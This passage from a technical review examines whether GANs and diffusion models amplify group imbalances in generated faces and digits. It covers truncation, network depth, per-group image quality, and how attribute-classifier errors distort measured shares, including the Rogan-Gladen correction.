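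*Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) examined three much larger sets, of 400,000 to 634,000 GAN faces, and found distributions of gender, ethnicity, age and head position similar to those in the training data. Sampling error is negligible with so many images, but the labels are a weakness. They came from automatic predictors with an accuracy of 88.5% for gender, 91% for ethnicity and only about 60% for eight age bands. The largest set also came from a StyleGAN2-ADA model that received a person's identity as a label and produced 60 images of each person. An identity normally fixes gender and ethnicity, so this model had less freedom to change the shares of each group than one that receives only noise.

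### What truncation does to a minority

The preserved shares all come from models that sampled their latent codes without restriction. In practice, people often used *truncation*, a setting that makes faces look better by avoiding unusual codes. The generator first computes the average latent code w̄. It then replaces each new code w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ × (w − w̄),

where ψ is the truncation level. At ψ = 1 nothing changes. At ψ = 0.5 every code moves halfway to the average, and at ψ = 0 every code is the average, so the model produces a single face over and over. The original StyleGAN paper calls this the "mean" face of FFHQ and reports that it looks similar in every network trained on that dataset.

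A simple calculation shows why pulling latent codes towards their average favours the majority. Tan and colleagues' method assumes that a flat boundary in the space of latent codes separates faces with an attribute from faces without it. Suppose the codes also follow a bell curve along the direction across this boundary. A 4% minority then occupies the tail that begins 1.75 standard deviations from the average. Setting ψ to 0.5 halves each code's distance from the average, so a code must start at least 3.5 standard deviations out to stay beyond the boundary. Only about 2 codes in 10,000 start that far out.

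| Minority share without truncation | At ψ = 0.75 | At ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 31% |
| 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 4% | 1% | 0.02% |

Real latent codes don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the numbers are only a guide. They still predict that truncation affects the smallest groups most, and that its effect depends on which group is the minority rather than on any property of that group.

When Maluleke and colleagues applied truncation to the FFHQ model, the proportion of Black faces fell from 4% to 0% at level 0.5, according to human labels, while the proportion of white faces rose. They then used an automatic classifier, which agreed with the FairFace labels on 84% of a test sample, to classify 10,000 faces at each of eleven levels from 1 (no truncation) to 0 (full truncation). Stronger truncation made the output more imbalanced in every model, and in the model trained on 80% Black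 faces, the Black share grew. Truncation therefore increases the share of whichever group is larger, so the same trained network can reproduce its training shares at one setting and produce no faces from a minority group at another.

Truncation moves other traits besides race towards the average. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) describes truncated faces as more frontal, with flatter lighting, much less facial hair and lighter skin. Truncation is appealing because it also removes visible flaws. When Maluleke and colleagues asked raters which of two images was more likely to be fake, they chose the untruncated image over one at level 0.5 in 58.7% of comparisons. In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023), however, FID worsened from about 37 to about 81 at level 0.5 because the set of images had lost so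 much variety. Guidance in diffusion models and temperature in other generators also trade variety for quality.

Tan and colleagues don't state their truncation setting, and their code repository still carries the notice "Code Coming Soon". But the shifts they found look too small for the usual amount of truncation to explain the disagreement between the two teams. By the bell-curve calculation, truncation at ψ = 0.7, a common choice, would cut eyeglasses from 20% to about 12% and Black faces from 2.5% to about 0.3%. Tan and colleagues reported falls to only 16% and 1.8%. Very mild truncation could still explain the shifts, as could labelling error or slight amplification by the network itself.

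The truncation setting still matters to anyone who uses such a model's output. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) tested face recognition on synthetic faces from a network trained on FFHQ and assumed that the faces inherit the dataset's distribution. For race, the evidence supports that assumption to within a few percentage points if the codes are untruncated, but at ψ = 0.5 it would be badly wrong.

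### Do minority faces look worse?

Maluleke and colleagues also compared the quality of the three FairFace models' images of each group. Raters again chose which face in a pair was more likely to be fake, making 54,000 comparisons among 3,000 images. The models' overall FID scores were almost identical (5.60, 5.63 and 5.68), but raters preferred images from the model trained on 80% white faces to those from the model trained on 80% Black faces in 53.9% of comparisons.

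The team ranked individual images with a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each image so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one image to the other. White faces made up 48% of the top quarter and 15% of the bottom quarter, while Black faces made up 26% of the top quarter and 32% of the bottom. Race could not be determined for another 41% of the bottom quarter, presumably because many of those images were badly distorted.

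Part of this gap also appears in real photographs. In 1,700 comparisons between real FairFace photographs, raters preferred the white face 55.2% of the time (±2.3 points). The photographs of Black people may have been technically worse, or the raters may have been biased; the paper's data can't separate these explanations. A generator should therefore be judged by whether it widens the gap. The supplementary counts allow this comparison because they record how often raters preferred a white face to a Black face from the same model.

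| Source of both faces | Comparisons | White face preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1,700 | 55.2% |
| Model trained on 80% Black faces | 1,458 | 54.7% |
| Model trained on 50% Black faces | 2,193 | 59.5% |
| Model trained on 20% Black faces | 1,173 | 60.4% |

When Black faces dominated the training data, the gap was about the same as in real photographs, but it was four to five points wider in the other two models. This suggests that Black faces needed a large majority in the training data to keep the gap from widening, since equal numbers were not enough. Only one network was trained on each split, and the same images appear in many comparisons, so the uncertainty is larger than the counts suggest.

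Maluleke and colleagues draw a related conclusion from the best images of each race, which tended to come from models trained on data in which that race was well represented. Of the 25 highest-ranked white faces, 18 came from the model trained on 80% white faces, 7 from the balanced model and none from the model trained on 20% white faces. If quality were unrelated to the split, the expected numbers would be about 13, 8 and 3. The corresponding counts for Black faces were 19, 4 and 2, with the same expected numbers. Neither departure is significant at the 5% level, and the pattern had almost disappeared among the top 500 faces of each race. The paper is also inconsistent, because its introduction describes the quality of Black faces as constant across the training sets, while its results section reports that quality rises with representation for both races.

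Mayer, Luzi and colleagues (2024) later found a much steeper effect in a simpler setting. In *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models*, they trained a variational autoencoder without labels on handwritten 3s and 6s, with the 3s in the majority. They then used a classifier to sort the output by digit and computed a separate FID for each.

| Ratio of 3s to 6s in training | FID of the 3s | FID of the 6s |
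|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.41 | 2.62 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.31 | 3.98 |
| 20 to 1 | 0.23 | 9.91 |

At 20 to 1, the minority's FID was 43 times the majority's (higher is worse), while the overall FID was slightly better than at 2 to 1. An overall score can therefore hide very poor results for a small group. Some of the rise in the minority's FID may be an artefact, because FID tends to be higher when computed from fewer images, and Mayer and colleagues don't say whether they used equal numbers of 3s and 6s. A model that kept the 20-to-1 ratio would produce a 6 in only about 50 of every 1,000 images. The experiment also didn't test other digits or make 3 the minority, so 6s might simply be harder for this model to generate than 3s.

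As a remedy, they proposed a second network that produces the generator's weights, along with a penalty when real and generated data lead to different weights. At a ratio of 20 to 1, this improved the minority's FID from 9.9 to 6.0, still far worse than the majority's, which worsened from 0.23 to 0.41.

Newer face generators can control which group each face belongs to instead of leaving it to chance. *SynthFaces* (2026) describes a synthetic dataset whose sampler sets age, race and gender, so that each labelled group receives its intended share. The pipeline still relies on generators that other teams trained on unbalanced data, and the paper warns that faces with combinations of traits that are rare in the training data may be less sharp or less varied.

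## Diffusion models of increasing depth, trained on 90/10 to 60/40 splits

The usual explanations for why a GAN drops a group involve its discriminator, so they do not apply to diffusion models, which have none. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues propose network depth as another cause of amplification. They trained unconditional diffusion models of five depths on digits and on faces, and the deeper models overproduced the majority more.

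The network that estimates the clean image is often a U-Net. Its first half is a chain of *encoding blocks*, which turn the noisy image into progressively smaller and more abstract descriptions. A middle block processes the most abstract description, and a second chain of blocks builds an image from it. Skip connections carry fine detail directly from the first half to the second. Each extra level usually halves the resolution. For example, the networks Roos and colleagues used process digits at 32, 16 and 8 pixels a side, and faces at 64, 32, 16 and 8. Hakemi and colleagues measure depth by the number of encoding blocks, which they varied from two to six.

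### Sixes, nines and celebrity faces

The digit models learned only from the 6s and 9s in MNIST, with 6s making up 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the training set. On the 90/10 set, the two-block model's output almost matched the training proportions, while the deeper models produced too few 9s. Hakemi and colleagues report consistent results for the other three splits.

The digits 6 and 9 are a good choice because a 9 is roughly an upside-down 6, so neither should be much harder to generate than the other. But 6s were the majority in every training set. The team didn't train a model on equal numbers of each digit, which would have shown whether deep networks tend to generate more 6s even from balanced data.

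The paper reports exact percentages for faces. The team trained models on CelebA, in which 41.68% of the faces are male, and generated 10,000 images. Besides the five depths, they included a larger two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one. The last column gives LPIPS, a measure of diversity that is higher when the generated images look less alike.

| Encoding blocks | Men in output | Change from training share | Ratio | LPIPS |
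|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.33% | −1.35 points | 0.97 | 22.91 |
| 2 (large) | 40.85% | −0.83 points | 0.98 | 23.26 |
| 3 | 39.18% | −2.50 points | 0.94 | 23.17 |
| 4 | 37.22% | −4.46 points | 0.89 | 25.65 |
| 5 | 30.36% | −11.32 points | 0.73 | 28.03 |
| 6 | 28.85% | −12.83 points | 0.69 | 29.12 |

With 10,000 images, the 95% interval for each share is a little under ±1 point. The large two-block model therefore reproduced the training share within sampling error, and the small one fell just outside it. The six-block model generated almost a third fewer men than the training share implies, a gap far larger than sampling error could explain.

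The decline is uneven. The two-block and six-block models differ by 11.5 points, and 6.9 of those points come from the step from four blocks to five. The difference between the two-block and three-block models is within sampling error.

The paper also compares faces that the four-block and six-block models generated from the same starting noise. In ten consecutive pairs, one blond man became a man with other hair and one man became a woman. The shares in the table imply a net loss of about one man per ten images, so these pairs agree with the table but add little to it. Another set of examples starts from noise that produced a minority face in shallow models and shows that deeper models generated a majority face instead. Some such switches would appear even if both models had identical shares, because the selection leaves out all the noise from which the shallow model generated a woman and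 the deeper one a man.

Blond men make up only 0.86% of CelebA. Hakemi and colleagues don't report the share of blond men among generated images because, they say, a meaningful result would require millions of samples, but far fewer would be enough. A model that matched the training share would produce about 86 blond men in 10,000 images, give or take 18, so a loss of a quarter would be noticeable. Detecting a loss of one tenth would take about 90,000 images. Labelling would be the harder problem, since a classifier that mistook 1% of all other faces for blond men would more than double the count.

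### How merging could favour the majority

The proposed explanation starts from an *energy landscape*, a surface over all possible images on which noise lies high and images resembling the training data lie low. Denoising moves an image downhill until it settles in a local minimum, the bottom of a basin. A minimum may correspond to one training image or to a blend of several. The argument then has four steps:

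1. Each additional encoding block makes the network's representation of an image more abstract.
2. More abstract representations produce a smoother landscape.
3. As the landscape becomes smoother, neighbouring minima merge into a single wider and shallower one.
4. If the merged minima came from different groups, the new minimum produces an image from the group that contributed the most.

Hakemi and colleagues base this on an analogy with *k-nearest-neighbours* classification, which labels a new item by a vote among the k training examples most similar to it. A larger k makes the result less sensitive to individual examples but also lets a common group outvote a rare one.

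Such a vote can amplify a 70/30 split. For example, suppose a grid of 40 minima, 28 from group A and 12 from group B, consists of ten blocks of four neighbours, and each block merges into one minimum.

| Contents of block | Number of blocks | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 A | 2 | 2 A |
| 3 A and 1 B | 5 | 5 A |
| 2 A and 2 B | 2 | tied: 1 A, 1 B |
| 1 A and 3 B | 1 | 1 B |

The ten merged minima are 8 As and 2 Bs, so group A's share has risen from 70% to 80%. Five of the Bs disappeared because each was alone in a block with three As.

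The paper illustrates the idea with a larger grid of 32 by 64 cells, which it reduces to 2 by 4 in four rounds. If the groups are scattered at random and a coin toss settles each tie, each round changes a group's share from p to 3p² − 2p³ on average.

| Initial share of A | After one round | After two | After three | After four | Part of B's share left after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
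| 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| 70% | 78% | 88% | 96% | 99.5% | 72% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 52% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 28% |

Hakemi and colleagues conclude from their grids that a stronger initial skew leads to greater amplification. In the calculation above, this holds for the proportion of its share that the minority loses, but not for the change in percentage points, because a majority that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points.

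### Testing the vote

The result of the vote depends on how the groups are arranged. If the 12 Bs in the small grid fill three whole blocks, the vote produces 7 As and 3 Bs, which preserves the 70/30 split. The split is also preserved on average, in any arrangement, if a merged minimum generates each group in proportion to its members instead of always generating the larger one. Amplification therefore occurs only if blocks contain a mix of groups and each merged minimum generates only its larger group.

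Digits fit the first requirement poorly. The images most similar to a handwritten 6 are nearly all other 6s, which is why nearest-neighbour classifiers rarely confuse 6s with 9s. Merging close neighbours should therefore join 6s with 6s and 9s with 9s, leaving each digit's share roughly unchanged. Faces fit the requirement better, because a man and a woman photographed in the same pose against the same background can be more alike pixel by pixel than two men in different poses.

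The formula can also be roughly compared with the face results. If the two-block model preserved the training share of 58% women, and each further block added one round of merging between randomly scattered groups, the formula would predict the following shares.

| Encoding blocks | Women, predicted | Women, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 61% |
| 4 | 68% | 63% |
| 5 | 76% | 70% |
| 6 | 86% | 71% |

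The vote has a much larger effect under random scattering than it would with real faces, so the lower measured shares do not refute the mechanism. The shape of the increase is harder to reconcile with it, because the predicted steps grow with every block, whereas the measured share jumps at five blocks and then almost levels off. Partial mixing could bring the totals into line, but the theory cannot predict how much mixing to expect at each depth, so it could fit almost any rising sequence.

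### What the two lemmas establish

The paper states the smoothing and majority steps as lemmas and refers to an appendix for the proofs. It gives only a definition for the merging step that connects them, in which nearby minima "may merge" when the landscape becomes smoother. Both lemmas have simple counterexamples.

The smoothing lemma treats abstraction as a contractive map, which brings points closer together. The energy of an abstract point is the energy of the corresponding point in the original space. Suppose the original energy is x² and abstraction halves every distance, so that x becomes z = x/2. The energy at z is then (2z)² = 4z², which has four times the curvature of the original. This contradicts the lemma, under which curvature should fall, because contraction squeezes the energy curve horizontally and makes its sides steeper.

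The same definition also rules out merging local minima. Mapping points back requires an invertible map, and a continuous map with a continuous inverse keeps every local minimum separate, however much it stretches or squeezes the landscape. Real encoders discard information, so they may well map different images to the same point, but then the map has no inverse and the lemma does not apply.

The majority lemma assumes that smoothing leaves the energy approximately unchanged in the region spanned by several minima, and it takes the merged minimum to be the lowest point in that region. But the lowest point can belong to either group. If two A minima have energy 1 and one B minimum has energy 0, the lowest point is at or near the B minimum. The lemma does not imply that the majority's minima are deeper than the minority's. If each minimum were equally likely to be the deepest, the probability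 that a merged minimum belongs to A would equal A's share of the original minima, and the model would on average reproduce the skew.

The lemma also assigns group labels only to the original minima, so labeling a new point between them requires an extra assumption. In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) also treat diffusion models as associative memories, which store patterns as minima of an energy landscape. They describe minima that match no training image and have their own basins. Such a minimum could be a new face of either gender, and the majority gender among the nearest training faces need not determine which.

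A group's share of the generated images depends on how much of the starting noise flows into its basins. One wide basin can produce more images than ten narrow ones, so counting a group's minima does not measure its share.

This leaves only the nearest-neighbour analogy to support the majority step. The analogy is weakest at the vote, because a classifier must choose one label, while a denoiser returns an image. The paper also gives a softer version of the vote, in which each training image x_i receives a weight proportional to exp(−‖q − x_i‖²/τ), where q is the noisy image. A larger τ spreads the weight over more training images. If τ is set to 2σ², these are exactly the weights an ideal denoiser uses to average its training images at noise level σ. An ideal model therefore averages many images while the noise is high. It still reproduces the group shares, because the weights concentrate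 on fewer images as the noise falls, so broad averaging alone does not amplify the imbalance.

The paper uses τ for the rate of change in a separate equation for the downhill movement, and compares it to k. This τ changes only how fast the image moves, not its path or the minimum where it ends, so it cannot make one group outweigh another.

These gaps in the explanation do not affect the measured shares. But because of them, the lemmas give no independent reason to expect amplification in deep networks that nobody has measured. In a theory by Dennehy and colleagues, by contrast, well-trained diffusion models recover the proportions of the groups in their training data.

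### Labels and training runs

The main text of the paper's first version, from May 2025, does not explain how the team sorted 10,000 faces per model into men and women. Labelling errors could account for the small shifts in the shallow models but would have to be very large to explain those in the deep ones. Suppose that every model actually produced 41.68% men and that the labels for women were always right. To get the table's figures, the labeller would have had to mistake 3% of the small two-block model's men for women, 11% of the four-block model's and 31% of the six-block model's. An error rate of 31% is implausible for clear faces, although the deep models' faces could have differed in some way that misled the labeller.

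Errors can also hide amplification. If a shallow model produced only 35% men, but its faces were so poor that the labeller got one in five wrong in each group, the measured share would be 41%:

0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.41.

The two-block model would then appear to nearly match the training split because its images were bad. The paper gives no image-quality scores by depth that would rule this out.

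It also reports one share for each face model, without a spread or a number of training runs. The order of the results is some evidence against chance. Both two-block models produced more men than the three-block model, and the share fell with each further block. If depth and everything that changed with it made no difference, the six models would fall into this order only once in 360 times, however much individual runs varied. The digit results are consistent, which makes chance even less likely as an explanation. Zhang and colleagues' three CelebA runs also agreed with each other, which suggests that variation between runs is modest.

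The sizes of the individual steps are less certain. If a second five-block model produced 34% men instead of 30%, the jump from four to five blocks would shrink to about three percentage points and the curve would look gradual. Several runs at each of these depths would show whether the jump is real.

### Depth, resolution and training

The large two-block model tests whether deeper networks amplify imbalance because they have more parameters. It had almost as many parameters as the six-block model but produced 40.85% men, about the same as the small two-block model. Hakemi and colleagues found a similar result with digits and conclude that the level of abstraction is responsible, rather than the number of parameters. The control supports their claim about parameters, at least for two-block networks. A larger model does not necessarily favour the majority, since Zhang and colleagues found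 that a wider diffusion model shifted attribute shares on CelebA less than a narrower one.

The control does not isolate abstraction, because adding encoding blocks also changes other properties of the network. The most important is the resolution at the *bottleneck*, the middle of the network, where the image representation is smallest. If each block after the first halves the resolution, a two-block network processes a 32-pixel digit at 32 and 16 pixels, while a six-block network continues down to a single cell that represents the whole digit. Distant parts of the image can interact directly in that cell, which could affect the choice between a 6 and a 9 without any merging of minima.

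The types of layer may also change with depth. Many U-Nets include attention layers, which also connect distant parts of an image, at only some of their levels. If attention layers first appeared in the fifth block, that could explain why most of the shift in faces occurred there. Separating these causes would require testing networks with more encoding blocks but the same bottleneck resolution, and networks with two blocks that shrink the image more sharply.

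Networks of different depth may also be at different stages of learning after the same number of training steps. The main text doesn't state how long the models were trained, so the six-block model may have been closer to or further from its final shares than the two-block model. Measuring the shares at several points during training would show whether it was. The sampler also needs to be the same for all depths, because its settings strongly affected the shares that Roos and colleagues measured.

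Hakemi and colleagues take the low LPIPS diversity scores of shallow models as a sign that their output depends on a small number of memorised images. But they do not report searching the training set for copies of the generated faces, or give the LPIPS of real CelebA photographs for comparison. If real photographs score about 29, the six-block model has the right amount of variety and the two-block model has too little. The low scores might then only mean that shallow networks generate poorer images. The increase in LPIPS with depth is also hard to reconcile with merging, which by itself would leave fewer distinct minima for images to end in.

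Another experiment in the paper comes closer to changing abstraction alone. Hakemi and colleagues gradually bypassed the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, so that the image was increasingly built from the less abstract information in the skip connections. With a complete bypass, the prompts "an actress", "a queen" and "a woman" gave almost the same picture. They interpret this as the model defaulting to a few memorised images, although removing the block may also have weakened the prompt's influence. They also used a partial bypass to improve image quality, but the abstract of *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* has not mentioned this method since its revision in September 2025.

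Nobody counted groups in that experiment, but the same intervention on the six-block face model would directly test the abstraction hypothesis, because the trained weights, data and sampler would stay the same. If abstraction causes the amplification, bypassing more of the middle block should raise the share of men from 29% towards 42%, as long as the faces remain clear enough to label.

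## How the labelling classifier changes the measured share

Most of the larger counts of generated images come from attribute classifiers, and even an accurate classifier can change the share that it measures. For group A, the effect depends on two rates. The *hit rate* is the proportion of As that the classifier labels as A, and the *false-alarm rate* is the proportion of Bs that it wrongly labels as A. Adding the correctly labelled As to the mislabelled Bs gives

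observed share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time for both groups, and 70% of the generated images show group A. It correctly labels 63% of all images as A and wrongly labels another 3% as A that show group B, so the measured share is 66%. There are more As to mislabel than Bs, so A loses more images than it gains. Equal error rates therefore pull every measured share towards 50%.

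This causes trouble when researchers take the training share from the dataset's own labels but the generated share from a classifier. In the following table, the training share of A is always 70%.

| True generated share | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Observed share | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 10% | 66% | Reduction |
| 75% | 90% | 10% | 70% | Reproduction |
| 70% | 98% | 15% | 73% | Amplification |

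All three apparent results are wrong. The models in the first and last rows reproduce the training share, while the one in the middle row amplifies it by five points.

### The same classifier for real and generated images

Zhang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using one classifier to measure both shares. They trained unconditional diffusion models and BigGAN, a 2019 GAN, on CelebA and on DeepFashion, a set of more than 800,000 clothing images. At regular intervals they saved a copy of the network and generated 10,000 images from each. The classifier then labelled attributes such as eyeglasses, wavy hair or long sleeves in the generated images and in real images held back from the generator's training.

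If the classifier's error rates are the same for both sets, subtracting one observed share from the other gives

observed change = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × true change.

The 90% classifier would thus report a change of five points as four, and would report no change if there was none.

The error that this design avoids can be large. Zhang and colleagues checked two classifiers, built on the image networks ResNeXt and Swin Transformer, against CelebA's own labels. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply approximately these shares for the same real validation photographs:

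| Attribute | CelebA's labels | ResNeXt classifier | Swin classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Male | 42.5% | 42.8% | 42.7% |
| Young | 74.7% | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| Wavy hair | 27.7% | 33.7% | 39.8% |
| Big lips | 15.3% | 21.6% | 34.0% |

Both classifiers overcount these minorities even when no generator is involved. If a model gave exactly 15.3% of its faces big lips, the Swin classifier would find them in about 34%, and a researcher who compared that with CelebA's labels would conclude that the minority's share had more than doubled. The overcounting probably occurs because Zhang and colleagues gave rare labels extra weight when they trained the classifiers.

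When the same classifier labelled both the training images and the generated images, the large diffusion model's average shift for clear-cut attributes fell to 0.71 percentage points on CelebA and 0.98 on DeepFashion. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, such as youth and wavy hair, the lowest averages during training were 3.25 and 4.73 points.

The low averages for clear-cut attributes partly reflect classifiers that miss rare attributes. The ResNeXt classifier has a hit rate of 59% for moustaches and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so a true loss of one percentage point would appear as only 0.57 points. The DeepFashion classifier is much weaker, and recognised none of the leather garments or square necklines in its validation images, though both attributes count as clear-cut. If a generator stopped producing them, the observed shares would hardly change. The DeepFashion classifier's accuracies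 are all multiples of 1/194, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues checked it on only 194 images.

On CelebA, the classifiers are reliable for gender and eyeglasses, but a small average change in share can still hide a large proportional loss for a rare attribute. About 2.1% of the validation faces are bald, so a fall of 0.71 percentage points would cut the share of bald faces by about a third.

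### Why attributes on a spectrum shift more

The classifier scores each image for an attribute and labels the attribute as present if the score is above a fixed boundary. Most faces either have eyeglasses or don't, so few eyeglasses scores fall near the boundary. Hair can be wavy to any degree, so many faces score close to the boundary for wavy hair, and a slight change in the images can move many of them across it.

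For example, suppose that about 30% of real faces have each attribute, the boundary is at 0, and every generated face scores 0.2 higher than its real counterpart. The real faces' scores for eyeglasses form two bell curves centred on −6 and +6, and their scores for wavy hair form a single curve centred on −1.05, all with a standard deviation of 2. The observed share then rises by only 0.05 percentage points for eyeglasses, but by 3.6 for wavy hair. The generator has made hair in general very slightly wavier, or changed the sharpness of the images in a way that affects the score, without replacing one group with another.

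Zhang and colleagues prove that if all scores rise by δ, the observed share rises by the proportion of images that had scored less than δ below the boundary. They classed an attribute as lying on a spectrum if the density of validation scores at the boundary was above 0.01. The gap between the two averages therefore results partly from how they sorted the attributes. Sorting alone would not produce it, because a generator that matched the real scores exactly would not shift the observed share for either kind of attribute.

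The rule applies only when all the scores shift by the same amount. If a generator replaced half of its faces with eyeglasses with faces without them, those images would move from one bell curve to the other, and a good classifier would detect nearly the whole loss. Clear-cut attributes are therefore the better test of whether a model preserves group shares. Zhang and colleagues also found that the score distributions of real and generated images were generally close, which is evidence against large changes in the shares of well-separated groups.

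People disagree about attributes on a spectrum too. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) had two annotators independently label the same 1,000 CelebA faces. They disagreed on 3 faces for eyeglasses, 23 for "male", 169 for "young" and 299 for wavy hair. For high cheekbones they disagreed on 512, about as many as if they had tossed coins. Without an agreed dividing line for such an attribute, the training data has no firm true share for a generator to reproduce.

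Bad training labels can also leave many images near the classifier's decision boundary. Annotators disagreed on only 17 faces about whether the mouth was slightly open, but a later audit found an open mouth in about 21% of the faces that CelebA labels as not having one. Zhang and colleagues' criterion places this attribute in the spectrum group. The grouping also depends on the classifier, since the Swin version moves bangs, blond hair and five o'clock shadow into the spectrum group. *Bias Analysis for Unconditional Image Generative Models*, an earlier version of the study, called the two groups "subjective" and "non-subjective".

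Labelling errors can make even a clear-cut training share uncertain. Wu and colleagues audited CelebA and found that 4.2% of its "male" labels and 0.2% of its "not male" labels were wrong. At those rates, the labelled share of 41.7% men would correspond to a true share of about 40%. This difference is larger than the shifts that Hakemi and colleagues measured in their two-block models.

### Correcting the observed share

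Solving the misclassification formula for the true share gives a correction:

true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

For the 90% classifier, an observed share of 66% is corrected to (66 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 70%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimator to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers and estimates the two rates from examples with known labels.

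Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested the same correction on images. In some tests they drew real CelebA photographs in fixed proportions, so they knew the true share. In others they used about 9,000 StyleGAN2 faces that four independent workers had labelled by hand.

| Images and attribute | True share | Observed share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
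| Photographs, gender | 70% | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| Photographs, black hair | 70% | 65.4% | 70.5% |
| Photographs, youth | 70% | 57.0% | 69.8% |
| StyleGAN2, gender, 97% accurate classifier | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2, gender, 86% accurate classifier | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |

The weaker gender classifier made a clear majority look almost like an even split, but the correction brought every estimate to within one percentage point of the true share. Teo and colleagues also trained a BigGAN on CelebA, where the correction raised the estimated share of the larger hair-colour group from 73% to 80%.

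The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when this gap is small. For big lips, the figures for Zhang and colleagues' ResNeXt classifier imply a gap of only 27 points. With 10,000 images, the correction would widen the 95% interval from ±0.8 points to ±3.0. A one-point error in the estimated false-alarm rate would move the corrected share by about another three points.

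Teo and colleagues measured their classifiers' error rates against the dataset's labels, so their corrected figure estimates the share that the dataset's labellers would have found in the generated images. This is the right quantity to compare with a labelled training share. Using this method, they found that images from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, a transformer-based GAN, were less skewed than the training data, CelebA-HQ. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) distinguishes two aims for a model, producing equal shares and matching the data. A move towards an even split is an improvement under the first aim but an error under the second. Several of the attributes compared, including smiling and youth, are matters of degree, so slight changes in appearance could explain part of the reduction in skew.

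### When the minority's images are worse

Whether researchers use the same classifier on real and generated images or correct the observed share, they assume the classifier has the same error rates on both. That assumption fails if the generator draws one group badly.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of the real images in each of two groups, A and B, so it measures a real 70/30 split as 68/32. A generator reproduces the 70/30 split exactly, but its images of B are so blurred that the classifier recognises only 80% of them. The measured share of A is then 72.5%, which looks like amplification by 4.5 points. Correcting this figure with the error rates from real images gives 75%, which is even further from the true 70%.

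The classifier is likely to label doubtful images as the majority. A classifier trained on unbalanced labels usually guesses the more common label when an image is unclear. For an attribute such as eyeglasses, a poorly generated image may also lack the feature that marks the minority.

Teo and colleagues found little sign of this problem in StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. Their gender and hair classifiers were about as accurate on generated faces as on real ones, usually within one or two percentage points. But before making this comparison, they discarded the 3% of GAN images that the human labellers could not identify. They report that the classifiers assigned these images to either class at random with low confidence. The classifiers had been trained on balanced data, so they had no majority label to default to. With other classifiers, or a generator that produces many more unclear images, the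 errors could favour the majority.

The classifier's error rates on one generator's images may therefore not apply to another's. Hand-labelling a random sample of images from each generator would measure these rates directly, provided the labellers counted unclear images separately instead of discarding them.

### Whether the shifts favour the majority

Zhang and colleagues average absolute differences, which discard the direction of each shift, so a large average is not evidence of amplification. Their appendix plots the generated and validation shares of each attribute during training, but they do not count how many shifts favoured the majority, and they draw conclusions only about the size of the shifts.

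One plausible cause is that generated faces vary less than real ones, which would favour the majority. Their scores would bunch more tightly around the average, which for a single bell curve lies on the majority's side of the boundary. In the wavy-hair example, reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 1.8 would lower the minority's share from 30% to 28%. Zhang and colleagues noticed less variation in the images from BigGAN and the small diffusion model, both of which had larger shifts than the large diffusion model. A signed comparison could show whether those shifts favoured the majority.

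*Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* reports that a diffusion model trained on FFHQ raised the share of women from 55.3% in the training data to 58% in the generated images. Another model, trained on FairFace photographs of Black and white people, raised the share of men from 51.4% to 54%. Both models increased the share of the gender that was already in the majority, so a general tendency to generate more women, or more men, cannot explain both results.

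These comparisons are between dataset labels and classifier labels, but the gender classifiers had reported accuracies of 99.9% and 99.15%, so their errors could account for less than one percentage point of either change. The first accuracy is doubtful because the paper reports testing that classifier on 300 images, and a single mistake would lower the figure to 99.7%. Each model generated as many images as it had trained on, so sampling error is also below one point. The larger weakness is that each result comes from only one network.

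### BigGAN and diffusion models of different sizes

Zhang and colleagues tested their diffusion network with 32, 64 and 256 channels, but left the 32-channel version out of the comparison because it could not produce realistic faces. On CelebA, the 64-channel model shifted both clear-cut and spectrum attributes much more than the 256-channel model did. By the end of training, BigGAN's shifts were about as large as the 64-channel model's, even though its quality score was close to the 256-channel model's.

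Zhang and colleagues suggest that mode collapse may explain BigGAN's result, but classifier error could also explain it. They describe the images from BigGAN and the 64-channel model as more "washed out", and paler, less detailed faces could change the classifier's scores and error rates even if each group's true share stayed the same. Hand-labelling a few hundred images from each model would help to separate the two explanations.

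BigGAN's result doesn't extend to GANs in general. In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, StyleGAN2-ADA kept shares better than diffusion models when trained on the larger balanced sets. The two studies used different GANs and training splits, so each ranking may depend on the particular models and data.

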